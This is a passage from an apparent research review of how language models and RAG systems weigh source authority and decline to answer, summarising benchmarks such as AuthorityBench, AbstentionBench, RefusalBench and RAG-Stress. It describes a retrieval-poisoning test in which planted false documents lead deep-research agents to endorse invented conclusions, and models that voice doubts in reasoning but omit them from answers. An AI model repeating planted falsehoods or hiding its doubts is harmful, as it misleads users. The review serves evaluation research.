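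A model that resists weak sources may resist strong ones too. Shapira and colleagues compared suggestions from the user with suggestions from sources described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. Half the suggestions were wrong and half would have corrected a mistake. Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of the user's suggestions and 98% of those from trustworthy sources. Opus 5 adopted 21% and 27%. Opus 5 turned down most of the good corrections, so its low rate on user suggestions is not enough to show that it was more discerning. Instructions meant to make the models defer less to users also led them to turn down good corrections. A test of how a model handles weak sources therefore needs a matching test with strong ones, since a model that rejects most suggestions would do well on the first test alone.

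Opus 5's resistance may not carry over to obscure subjects. A model can resist on an exam question because it already has its own answer, which it doesn't have for a question about the Vessing Bridge. None of these tests let a model say it doesn't know. Ravikiran and Vohra classed refusals as invalid and excluded them from the switching rates.

### Ranking websites by authority

In these experiments the label states what kind of source the text comes from. More often, a RAG system has only a web address, and the model has to infer the source's authority from that. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested this ability on 10,000 web domains with five small open models, three from the Qwen3 family and two Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. It measured authority by PageRank, the measure on which Google built its search engine. A page has a high PageRank if many other pages with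 a high PageRank link to it.

Given only the domain names, Qwen3-32B ranked lists of ten domains with a rank correlation of about 0.75 with PageRank, where 1 is complete agreement. The Llama models reached about 0.67 at best. When two domains had very different PageRank scores, the larger Qwen3 models almost always picked the higher-scoring one. When the scores were close, Qwen3-32B picked it only 37% of the time. This is below chance, which suggests that the model was following a cue that conflicts with PageRank or that it favored one answer position.

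Giving the models text from the web pages often made their rankings worse. How much worse depended on how many pages they read at once, as these correlations for Qwen3-32B show.

| Domains scored together | Name only | Name and page text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Two | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Ten | 0.74 | 0.63 |

Yao and colleagues suggest that long and varied texts dilute the model's attention and draw it toward surface features such as fluency, which have little to do with authority. The table fits that explanation, since the text of a single page did no harm. Text also helped on the close pairs, where it raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 37% to 73%. A model that answers from ten retrieved pages faces the conditions in the bottom row and must also answer the question. Judging the sources in a separate step, from their addresses alone, is probably safer.

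PageRank is a questionable standard for authority because it measures how well linked a site is, which is closer to popularity. In this dataset the social media sites had an average score of 6.0 and the government sites 5.7, so a model that agreed perfectly with PageRank would have rated social media slightly higher on average. Qwen3-32B gave the site of Xinjiang's education department a 9, against a PageRank of 2, and Yao and colleagues accept that the model was right. The correlations with PageRank therefore probably understate how well the models recognize official sources.

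The researchers also used this ability to select sources. For 120 yes/no questions, mostly on medicine, science and current affairs, they collected ten web pages each, some with high PageRank and some with low. A model scored the pages' addresses, and the researchers included only the top one, three or five pages in the prompt. With the top page alone, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 58% to 77%. Choosing the page by relevance instead lowered accuracy in four of the five models, which is consistent with the older finding that relevance is a poor guide to what to believe.

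This filter would not help when every page is weak. It always passes on the highest-scoring pages, however low their scores, and the final prompt required "yes" or "no".

### Research agents and planted documents

A deep research system plans an investigation, runs many searches and writes a long report, so it has more chances than a chatbot to notice that a claim rests on a poor source. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such systems do notice. They ran two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. For each of 100 research tasks, they set a false conclusion and generated documents that supported it, with different publishers and in different formats. One conclusion was that the chemistry program Gaussian 23 has a new keyword that solves a certain modeling problem,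 but no such keyword exists.

The systems kept their ordinary web search, which returned ten results per query, and by default up to three planted documents appeared among the results. The planted documents were therefore never the only evidence on the task, but when a keyword was invented, they were probably the only pages that mentioned it. No report reached the false conclusion without planted documents.

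When the publisher was a leading institution, 61.0% of reports endorsed the false conclusion, compared with 57.7% for a medium-authority publisher and 46.2% for a low-authority publisher such as a hobbyist forum or personal blog. Replacing a leading institution with a low-authority publisher lowered endorsement by 14.8 points, but close to half of reports still endorsed the false conclusion even though better evidence was available.

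Format had a larger effect. Adoption was 61.0% for academic papers, 53.0% for blog articles, 44.0% for news articles and 37.5% for social media posts. The formats rank in the same order by length, from papers of 1,200 to 2,000 words down to posts of at most 300. A longer document has room for more detail and may turn up in more searches, and the experiment doesn't separate these advantages from the prestige of the format.

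The two comparisons also don't cover the case where only low-authority sources are available. When Zhu and colleagues varied the publisher, every document was formatted as an academic paper, with an abstract, methods and references. When they varied the format, every publisher was a leading institution. Neither comparison includes a short forum post by an unknown author, which a search in a data void is likely to return. Adoption might be well below 46.2% for such a post, though the figures don't show by how much.

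Zhu and colleagues also tested a commercial product, Gemini Deep Research, which was far more sensitive to authority. Adoption was 54% for high authority, 46% for medium and 8% for low. The researchers couldn't alter Gemini's web search, so they supplied the documents through its interface for local files, which may have affected how it treated them. Even so, the 8% is the best evidence in these experiments that a system can heavily discount a weak source. It doesn't show that Gemini would have answered "unknown" if it had found only weak sources, because here it could write a report from other material.

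The count covers only reports that endorsed the false conclusion as their own. The remaining reports can't be read as refusals, because they include both reports that called the claim uncertain and reports that never mentioned it. The results therefore don't show how many reports gave a good hedged answer.

Planting more documents made little difference in the open-source systems. The average adoption rate was 54.7% with one document, 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. This seems to conflict with the strong effect of repetition on Schuster and colleagues' models. One possible reason is that the planted documents were written separately, not copied exactly. Another is that a single document was already enough to change the systems' answers wherever they could be changed.

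The timing of the planted documents mattered much more. The system adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the documents appeared in the first search, and in 85.5% when they appeared after the last search, just before it wrote the report. Later searches evidently displaced some of the false evidence, so they may not offer this protection on questions where they find nothing better.

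The models could recognize the documents as false when asked to judge them. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with web search each judged it misleading, and the five included the three models that powered the research systems. Yet these three models used the same documents as evidence when writing a report on another question. In DeerFlow, an instruction to verify important claims and to qualify or omit weakly supported ones reduced adoption from 60–76% to 37–57%, depending on the model. The researchers tested the instruction only on papers from leading institutions, so its effect on weak sources is unknown.

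### Preferring one source and rejecting the only one

A model can choose the stronger of two sources just by ranking them, but to decide whether to answer from a single source, it has to compare the chance that the source is right with a threshold such as 0.75. A model that ranks sources very well can therefore still be useless at deciding when to answer "unknown".

Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 9 the county register deserves a 9, the forum post a 2 and the unsigned travel page a 1. A model that scores them 9, 7 and 6 ranks them correctly and will follow the register whenever it is available. But if the rule is to answer only from sources that score at least 5, the same model will accept the forum post when the register is missing. Such errors are realistic, since Yao and colleagues found that the models they tested tended to overrate low-authority sites when they scored them one at a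 time. Qwen3-32B, for example, gave a 6 to Tieba, a Chinese forum platform with a PageRank of 0.

The two tasks also require different kinds of reply. A model that prefers the register still copies an answer from a document, as it does in ordinary RAG use, but to reject the forum post it has to reply "unknown" even though the post directly answers the question.

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, gave the same models two tasks about invented subjects, so the models couldn't rely on parametric knowledge. In one task, the only relevant document was untrustworthy, such as fan fiction, and the prompt told the model to ignore untrustworthy sources and to abstain if it wasn't confident. Every model still repeated the document's claim more than 35% of the time, and most did so nearly always. In the other task, a reliable document contradicted an unreliable one, and the models did much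 better.

The models, which included GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are well over a year old. They could all identify the better sources when Ahdritz and Kleiman asked them separately, so ignorance of the sources' standing probably doesn't explain their results. Models that reasoned before answering did better, apparently because they could write down a judgment of the source and act on it, although some wrote a warning about the document and repeated its claim anyway.

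## Tests of whether models decline to answer

Ahdritz and Kleiman's task, in which the only relevant document is untrustworthy, is unusual. Most researchers who test abstention instead ask a question that nobody can answer, delete the key sentence from a passage, or replace it with a false one. These cases are easier to grade. If no passage gives a weight limit for the Vessing Bridge, any figure is a guess, but if the only source is an anonymous post, the right response depends on the post's reliability and the stakes.

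Poor results on these tests suggest that models will also answer from weak evidence, because a model that answers with no evidence is unlikely to decline when it retrieves a figure from a forum post. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact scores matter less than the patterns.

### Unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. A model should abstain in six scenarios: when a question has no known answer (such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics), rests on a false premise, calls for a personal opinion, concerns facts that have changed since the model's training, has an unclear meaning, or comes with text that lacks a necessary detail.

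The missing-detail scenario is the closest to RAG. In one example, a passage describes events that the University of Chicago holds in January, May and the summer, and the question is what it holds every February. Qwen2.5-32B correctly replied that the passage doesn't contain the answer. This is the no-answer case, which a model can recognise without judging who wrote the passage.

The main measure was abstention recall. The table gives it for six of the 20 models.

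| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1-32B | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 81% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |

s1.1 is Qwen2.5-32B with extra training in step-by-step reasoning, and DeepSeek R1 Distill is Llama 3.3 70B with similar training. In these two pairs, reasoning training raised accuracy a little and lowered abstention recall by an average of 24 points. Size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 had a recall of 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion.

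Kirichenko and colleagues made one of the benchmark's questions by removing the context from a maths problem, leaving only "How many bolts in total does it take?" The model s1.1 treated the question as being about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000. They also found that reasoning models often expressed doubts while working on a problem but left them out of the final answer. A model could similarly note in its reasoning that a post is anonymous and still answer "18 tonnes" without a warning.

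This seems to conflict with the SMeL Test, where models that reasoned were better at rejecting untrustworthy documents. The prompts may explain the difference. The SMeL prompt told models to ignore such documents, so they had a rule to apply when reasoning, while the main AbstentionBench runs gave them no such rule.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tried a system prompt that told models to reply "I don't know" when there was too little evidence for a definite answer, and to ask for clarification when a question was vague or made incorrect assumptions. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, with little increase in needless refusals. The researchers doubt that the prompt fixes the underlying problem, which they take to be an inability to reason about uncertainty. The prompt didn't mention the authority of sources. A model could treat a lone forum post as insufficient evidence,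 but none of the six scenarios tests this.

The scoring also blurs the distinction between abstaining and giving a hedged answer, which matters when sources are weak. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged whether each reply was an abstention, and a reply with enough caveats could qualify. An answer such as "Unknown, although one forum post mentions 18 tonnes" might count as an abstention. The judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample of replies. Its prompt also stated whether the tested model should have abstained, which may have influenced its judgments of borderline replies.

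### What counts as sufficient

A RAG system can decline only if it can detect that its documents are insufficient. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines documents as sufficient for a question if someone could construct a plausible answer from the information in them, whether or not that answer is true. Documents are insufficient if the information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

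Under this definition, documents can be sufficient even if the answer they contain is wrong. Joren and colleagues chose this definition because a working system has to judge its documents without knowing the right answer. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro apply the definition, and its labels were correct for 93% of 115 difficult examples that people had also labelled.

An anonymous post that gives 18 tonnes is therefore sufficient for the bridge question. Adding the county register, which gives 12, would improve the evidence but could change the label from sufficient to insufficient, because the two documents contradict each other and the definition does not rank a register above a post.

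The researchers used these labels to analyse answers from Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Gemma 2 27B on three sets of questions. One set, Musique, has questions that require two to four linked facts to answer. The documents were insufficient for 55.4% of these questions.

Giving the models documents made them less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and for GPT-4o from 34.4% to 31.2%. Much of this drop was appropriate, because the documents often supplied the answer. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the documents were insufficient. In those cases the larger models were right 35% to 62% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. Wrong answers were usually more common than abstentions, although Claude abstained more than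 GPT-4o and Gemini did.

A system shouldn't decline every time its documents fall short, because the model sometimes answers correctly anyway. Some of the correct answers were to yes-or-no questions, which a model can guess. In other cases the model already knew the answer, or knew part of it and got the rest from the documents. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its chance of being right, and had the system decline when the combined score was low. This raised accuracy by 2% to 10% on the questions the system answered. The method would be less useful in a data void, because a forum post that states a figure would be labeled "sufficient", which would tend to raise the score.

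### Damaging the evidence

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, began with questions that models could answer from the supplied text and then damaged the question or the text. Language models made the changes by following 176 different instructions, and a change went into the benchmark only if every model that checked it approved. There are six kinds of fault:

- ambiguity
- contradiction
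- missing information
- a false premise
- the wrong level of detail, such as two people's salaries when the question is about a city's average income
- a request for an opinion or prediction that facts can't settle

Each fault has three levels of severity. At the mildest, the question is still answerable, so refusing is too cautious. At the other two, the model should refuse.

Each model had to answer or give a code that named the fault. A refusal counted as correct only if the code was right, so the scores understate how often models declined. On questions with a single document, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy, at 73.0%. With several documents per question, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, reached 47.4%. RAG systems normally supply several documents, so the lower figures are more relevant to them. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for up to 4,096 tokens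 (word fragments) before answering improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point.

GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3% of the single-document cases where it should have, but it also refused in more than 60% of the answerable ones. Models that missed fewer refusals generally also made more unnecessary ones.

The benchmark includes low-authority sources only where they disagree with better ones. In one example, official records give Paris as the capital of France and a blog gives Lyon, and the correct response is to answer "Paris". If two credible sources conflict, such as an archive and a history book that date a treaty to different years, the correct response is to refuse. The benchmark thus uses authority to resolve conflicts but never treats low authority alone as a reason to refuse. None of the six refusal codes means "unreliable source", so a model that refused to rely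 on a lone blog would have no accurate code for its reason.

### How search affects abstention

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) let models run their own searches, whereas the tests above supplied text in advance or used none. Their benchmark has 594 unanswerable questions and 594 answerable ones of similar length and subject. They tested nine models on these questions, with and without a tool that searched a 2025 copy of Wikipedia. The models included GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini, Kimi-K2 and two versions of Qwen3-235B.

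On average, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% and lowered abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. But one small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for most of the fall in abstention, dropping from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only modestly, from 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. In a separate test of o4-mini, abstention fell somewhat more, from 52.3% with no searches to 46.3% with up to 19.

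The content of the documents mattered far more than whether the model searched. For each unanswerable question, Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check each retrieved document for signs that the question had no answer, such as a statement that the matter is uncertain. They then grouped the questions by how many of the documents contained such a sign.

| Documents indicating that the question has no answer | Abstention rate across six models |
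| --- | --- |
| None | 16–20% |
| Some, but no more than half | 36–57% |
| More than half | 72–84% |
| All | 89–99% |

The top row is the closest of these tests to the low-authority-only case. The documents contained no warning, and the models answered more than four in five of the questions they should have declined. A forum post that just states a weight limit also contains no warning. Pages where the writer admits ignorance are also scarce, because people mostly write about what they know. Only 13% to 22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions contained a sign of this kind.

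Two features of the analysis weaken the comparison. Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini only whether a document gave a reason to abstain, so the top row probably includes irrelevant pages as well as pages that supported an answer. They also grouped searches by what each one happened to return, so the questions in the bottom row may have been easier to recognise as unanswerable. When they added ten artificial documents about missing information to the collection for each question, average abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. They suggest that these documents ranked too low in the search results or that other pages outnumbered them.

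One of their examples shows how a speculative claim can replace "unknown". Without search, Kimi-K2 replied that Atlantis has no accepted coordinates because nobody has shown that it existed. After one search, it called the Richat Structure in Mauritania the most promising location and gave its latitude and longitude, expressing only slight doubt.

Xie and colleagues also replaced Wikipedia with a noisier collection of web pages with no Wikipedia text. The average abstention rate on unanswerable questions hardly changed, from 50.2% to 50.1%, but the models used 3.6 times as much computation per correct response. They evidently responded to the poorer material by searching more rather than declining more often. But the pages weren't necessarily from low-authority sources, and the models' replies to answerable questions changed little.

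Changing the prompt had a larger effect. Telling six models that a question might be unanswerable, and that they should reply "I don't know" if so, raised average abstention from 50.2% to 60.2% and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points. Adding five worked examples raised abstention to 63.4%. The examples included questions about the name of the US president in 2050 and the capital of the moon. A model can learn from these examples to decline certain kinds of questions, but they contain no documents, so they can't train it to decline because a source is unreliable.

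### False passages and irrelevant passages

In the tests described so far, the reason to decline was visible in the question or the text. In *After Retrieval, Before Generation*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025) included cases where the retrieved passage states a definite but false answer. Their dataset has 36,266 multiple-choice questions, each with "I don't know" as one of four options. To compare the models fairly, they supplied one passage to stand for the retrieved documents and another for the model's own knowledge.

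About 30% of the questions belong to a condition called "refuse to answer". One example is which processor the iPhone 16 has. It has the A18, but the researchers changed this to A17 in the passage, and the text that represents the model's own knowledge is blank. The correct choice is "I don't know". In a parallel condition, the passage is unaltered and the correct choice is the answer in the passage.

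The design therefore rewards a model for declining false passages and accepting true ones, but Dai and colleagues describe no difference in the sources that would help it tell them apart. A model could recognise the A17 as an older chip, but for an unfamiliar subject it would have to guess. The researchers kept a question in the refusal condition only if GPT-4-turbo and Llama 3 70B both chose a wrong answer from the material. They also built BRIDGE, a method that chooses between the retrieved text, the model's own knowledge and a refusal. It was 5% to 15% more accurate than the alternatives on the dataset.

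In *UniKnow*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) sorted questions by whether the model knew the answer and whether the passage contained one. A model counted as knowing an answer if it was right in at least seven of ten attempts without a passage, and as not knowing it if it was wrong in all ten. In the "unknown" condition, the model didn't know the answer and the passage was irrelevant, so the correct response was to abstain. The researchers either drew the irrelevant passage at random or used a high-ranking search result that lacked the answer.

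But if the passage does state an answer, Kim and colleagues expect the model to give it, even when researchers have replaced the true answer with a false one. They assume that every passage is accurate because they want to measure only whether models use relevant information. So when a model knows nothing about a subject and reads a false passage, Dai and colleagues would want it to say "I don't know", while Kim and colleagues would want it to repeat the falsehood. Source labels could determine which response is right, but neither design uses them to do so.

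Kim and colleagues tested small open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. Methods that did well in one situation often failed in others. A version the researchers trained on every situation did best overall.

Their summary measure, the reliability score, also has a property that matters when weak evidence is common. If r is the share of questions that a model answers correctly and a is the share it declines, the formula simplifies to

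r + a(1 − a).

Suppose a model can answer 40 of 100 questions correctly and should decline the other 60. If it does that, it scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.64. If it declines only 50 and answers ten wrongly, it scores 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.65. Once a model has declined half the questions, further refusals lower its score even when they are correct. The score would therefore be a poor guide for a system that receives mostly obscure questions. The main comparison avoids this problem by scoring each condition separately.

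### An anonymous post as the only source

Suppose the true weight limit on the Vessing Bridge is 12 tonnes, and the only retrieved document is an anonymous post that gives it as 18 tonnes. Applying each test's rules to this case shows that the tests measure little about how models handle weak sources.

| Test by | How its rules treat the post |
| --- | --- |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | The passage contains an answer, so the missing-detail scenario doesn't apply |
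| Joren and colleagues | The documents are sufficient, although "18 tonnes" is a wrong answer |
| Muhamed and colleagues | None of the six faults applies, so the model should answer |
| Xie and colleagues | The question has an answer, so only "12 tonnes" is correct |
| Dai and colleagues | "I don't know" is correct because the figure is false |
| Kim and colleagues | "18 tonnes" is correct if the model doesn't know the limit |

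Only Dai and colleagues' rules favour declining, and they do so because the figure is false, not because the post is anonymous. If the post gave the right limit, the correct response under these rules would be to repeat it. A user who has only the post can't tell whether the figure is right, and so can't apply the rules.

None of these tests measures the effect of an authority instruction either. Schuster and colleagues varied the source and offered "Can't be answered" as an option, but they always supplied two sources that disagreed. The SMeL Test comes closest, but its fan fiction is an easier case than a forum post because the writer doesn't intend it to be true.

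A direct test could adapt the official-records and blog example in *RefusalBench*. It would replace France with an invented country, so that the model couldn't rely on its own knowledge, and supply one sentence naming the capital. Half the prompts would attribute the sentence to official records and half to an anonymous blog, and each would state the penalty for a wrong answer. When the penalty is high, a model should answer from the records but decline to answer when it has only the blog. Running the same prompts with and without an instruction about source authority would show whether the instruction makes the model better at distinguishing the two sources or just more likely to refuse.

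## Experiments with instructions about sources

Researchers have run parts of such a test by telling models how to treat their sources. They have used four kinds of instructions, which require different replies when the only document on the Vessing Bridge is an anonymous post that gives 18 tonnes.

| Instruction | Reply to the bridge question if the model follows it exactly |
| --- | --- |
| Rate the source's reliability first | A low rating, followed by whatever the rest of the prompt requires |
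| Prefer authoritative sources | 18 tonnes, because there is no better source to prefer |
| Use only the documents | 18 tonnes |
| Say "unknown" if the support is inadequate | 18 tonnes or "unknown", depending on what counts as adequate |

Developers often put several instructions about sources in one prompt, and one can undo the effect of another. A model told to check a document and also to treat it as the main source may trust it more than it would without these instructions.

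### Rating the source first

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models give more weight to reliable sources and whether instructions help. Its benchmark, Learn2Discern, came out in July 2026 and has 4,248 questions with numerical answers, drawn from trivia and general-knowledge collections, real search queries, American opinion surveys and World Bank statistics.

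A model first answers a question from its own knowledge. The researchers then tell it that a named news site "said the answer is" a certain figure and ask what its answer is now. The figure is the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three, so about a fifth of the claims are true. The researchers chose 132 real news sites, with equal numbers of more and less reliable sites at each of three levels of popularity. They measured reliability with a score that combines several organisations' ratings, and popularity with PageRank, which Yao and colleagues had treated as a measure of authority.

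Let P₁ be the model's first answer, P₂ its second, C the claimed figure and T the true one. The size of the update is

Δ = |P₁ − P₂|,

and the improvement that the claim offers is

I = |P₁ − T| − |C − T|,

which is positive when the claim is closer to the truth than the model's first answer. Source discernment is the rank correlation between Δ and the site's reliability, and truth discernment is the rank correlation between Δ and I. Both run from −1 to 1, with chance at 0. A third measure, correct defence, is the share of correct first answers that the model keeps when the site's claim is false.

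Suppose a model first estimates the bridge's limit at 10 tonnes, the true limit is 12, and a news site says 24. Adopting the site's claim would raise the model's error from 2 tonnes to 12, an improvement of 2 − 12 = −10, so a discerning model should barely change its answer. If it adopts the claim, its update is 14. A model that adopts every claim makes its largest updates for the most extreme claims, so its truth discernment can be negative.

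The 13 models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In about 670,000 trials, source discernment was 0.03 overall, and no model exceeded 0.06. The correlation between the size of the update and the site's popularity was 0.07. Popularity and reliability therefore both had little influence, though popularity had roughly twice as much as reliability.

Ashkinaze and colleagues also compared pairs of sites making the same claim on the same question. Models updated more for the more reliable site 51% or 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. This comparison avoids a problem with the correlations above, which may understate what the models can do because an update on a question about a national economy can be far larger than one on a question about a percentage.

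Truth discernment varied more, from −0.25 in Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 0.22 in GPT-5. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct first answers, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its source discernment was only 0.032, lower than that of the older GPT-4o. This suggests that GPT-5 resisted false claims because it already had the correct answers, rather than because it recognised poor sites. That would be little help with a question about an obscure bridge. Models also handled claims worst on the datasets where their own first answers were least accurate.

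A sensible model might discount a user's report of what a site said, whatever the site, so the researchers told GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini that the model itself had searched the web and found the claim. Source discernment stayed close to zero. All 13 models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and the newer models that Shapira and colleagues tested did respond to a source's stated accuracy. But a site's name doesn't state its accuracy, so the model would still have to judge that for itself.

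The main comparison of instructions used a plain question and four alternatives.

| Prompt | What the model had to do | Effect compared with the plain question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step-by-step | Reason before answering | Improved two measures related to truth |
| Reliability | Rate the site from 0 to 1, then move more for a reliable site | Raised source discernment, to 0.089 |
| Bayesian | Treat its first answer as a prior and the site's reliability as the strength of the evidence | Raised source discernment but lowered truth discernment |
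| Defence | Decide whether its first answer was correct | Raised the share of correct first answers it kept |

The reliability prompt raised source discernment to 0.089, about three times the overall figure but still a very weak correlation. The Bayesian prompt made results on truth worse because models made larger updates in general and gave up more of their correct answers. A prompt about reliability can thus make a model both more sensitive to sources and more credulous.

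The ratings that the reliability prompt makes the models write down also help locate the remaining errors. The models misjudged many sites (their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the sites' measured reliability) and then acted only partly on their judgments (the size of their updates had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings). Both problems could be worse in a data void, where the sites are less familiar than news outlets and the model has no firm answer of its own to keep.

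Every prompt in the five conditions required a number, so the model could not decline to answer. The reliability prompt included the rule "For less reliable sources, update minimally", which makes sense if the model's first answer was well founded. Telling a model to distrust a source helps only if it has something better to rely on or can say "unknown". For the Vessing Bridge, the first answer would be a guess, so a model that followed the rule would reject the forum's 18 tonnes in favour of a number with even less support.

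Ashkinaze and colleagues also surveyed 299 American chatbot users, with quotas matching the US population by age and sex. Of the 144 whose answers they used for the question on sources, 96% agreed that a chatbot should shift its answer more in response to reliable sources. 83% said they would trust a chatbot less if it didn't, and 84% said they would use it less. Among all 299, 93% agreed that a chatbot should shift its answer more in response to claims that bring it closer to the truth, and 84% agreed that it should keep a correct answer when a source contradicts it.

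The last two principles are easy to endorse but hard to follow, because the model isn't told in advance which claims are true. Users could reasonably want a chatbot to say that it doesn't know when the source is poor and its training doesn't supply the answer, but the survey didn't cover this third response.

### Using only the documents

Developers tell models to keep to the documents so that they don't fill gaps with invented facts. The instruction also removes one defence against a bad document, the model's own knowledge. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting harm in October 2026 with fifteen systems, including recent models such as GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi-K3.

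The experiment compared two prompts that differed only in their policy on sources. Under the strict policy, the documents were the primary source of truth, and the model had to "Answer concisely even if the documents appear mistaken". Under the soft policy, the model could use the documents but should "prefer your own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts".

For each question, the researchers changed one statement in a passage so that it supported a particular wrong answer. In one case, the right answer was Tomb Raider and the edited passage supported Uncharted. A small model, Llama-3-8B, kept the right answer under the soft policy but switched to Uncharted under the strict one. The main measure, the misleading rate, is the share of questions on which a model gave the planted answer, counting only questions it had answered correctly without documents. The table gives average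 rates for TriviaQA-RC, one of three sets of general questions.

| Systems | Strict policy | Soft policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven models reached through an API, including GPT-5.6 | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Four search agents trained by reinforcement learning | 48.0% | 37.6% |

Across the three sets, the gap between the policies averaged 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points, and it persisted when the researchers reworded the policies in a smaller test. On English medical exam questions, GPT-5.6 chose the planted option 21.4% of the time under the strict policy and 9.8% under the soft one, though the prompts differed by only one sentence.

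The strict policy had little benefit. With unaltered passages from TriviaQA-RC, average accuracy was almost the same under both policies. In a separate test of two small models on 500 questions, the strict policy raised the misleading rate by 14.0 and 9.7 points and didn't clearly help either model correct its own mistakes when the passage was true.

Zhou and colleagues' published system prompt for the experiment includes the line "Passage numbers identify input order, not source credibility", which is meant to keep the model from trusting the first passage merely because it comes first. But the prompt gives no standard for credibility and requires a single answer. The misleading rate excludes every question the model couldn't answer on its own, so it doesn't cover obscure subjects, where the soft policy would offer much less protection.

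A developer can combine the instruction "use only the documents" with permission to decline. In *Know Or Not*, Foo, Prasad and Khoo (2025) tested this combination on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Their software, KnowOrNot, breaks a collection of documents into separate facts and writes a question about each. It then removes the fact that answers a question and records whether the model declines to answer. The 331 questions concerned immigration, pensions, health insurance and driving rules in Singapore.

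A basic prompt told the model to cite its sources and to say when it found no relevant information. A conservative prompt told it to rely strictly on the supplied material and to abstain if the answer wasn't there. A third prompt presented the material as a narrator's statement and asked for the narrator's opinion, a technique other researchers had used to keep models close to a text. These are the shares of questions that GPT-4o declined.

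| Material in the prompt | Basic | Conservative | Narrator's opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All the remaining facts | 26.6% | 49.2% | 32.0% |
| The five most similar facts | 40.2% | 60.7% | 38.4% |

The conservative prompt raised the abstention rate by at least 20 percentage points. Still, in the better of the two conservative conditions, the model answered nearly 40% of the questions, when under its instructions it should have abstained on all of them. Only a third of those answers were even partly correct, so about a quarter of all the questions got a mostly incorrect answer.

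GPT-4o declined to answer less often when it was given every remaining fact than when it was given only the five closest, perhaps because the longer prompt contained more material that seemed relevant. A RAG system that adds pages when it finds no good source might therefore make "unknown" less likely.

All the remaining facts came from the same policy documents, so KnowOrNot tests the no-answer case and not the handling of weak sources.

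### Checking a passage before relying on it

One remedy is to have the model check whether a document is trustworthy and let it decline to answer if not. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) tested this in November 2026 on 3,629 questions about news events. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages of similar length and style: one supporting the true answer, one supporting a false answer and one containing no answer. Every prompt allowed the reply "NOT_SUPPORTED".

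About half of the questions are about events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the models' training cutoffs. Without a passage, the six models answered only 1.3% to 10.0% of these correctly. When the passage is false, these questions closely resemble the low-authority-only case, because the model can rarely answer from memory, has one document that gives an answer, and can decline. The main difference is that the passages have no named source, so the model can't compare a register with a forum and has to judge a text that reads like news.

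A baseline prompt let models use both the passage and their own knowledge. With this prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 80.9% of the recent questions when the passage had no answer, but when the passage gave a false answer, it repeated that answer 71.6% of the time. Other models repeated false answers even more often. A model that declines when the passage has no answer may therefore still accept a doubtful claim.

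The Verify prompt required the model to first "verify whether the provided context is sufficient and trustworthy", and to use the passage as the primary basis for its decision. The table gives the results for the recent questions.

| Model | False answers repeated: baseline | False answers repeated: Verify | Correct answers from true passages: baseline | Correct answers from true passages: Verify |
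| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.6% | 60.9% | 71.6% | 56.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 76.9% | 82.0% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.4% | 89.0% | 82.7% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 92.0% | 91.2% | 86.9% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.1% | 94.0% | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% | 94.2% | 86.2% | 83.7% |

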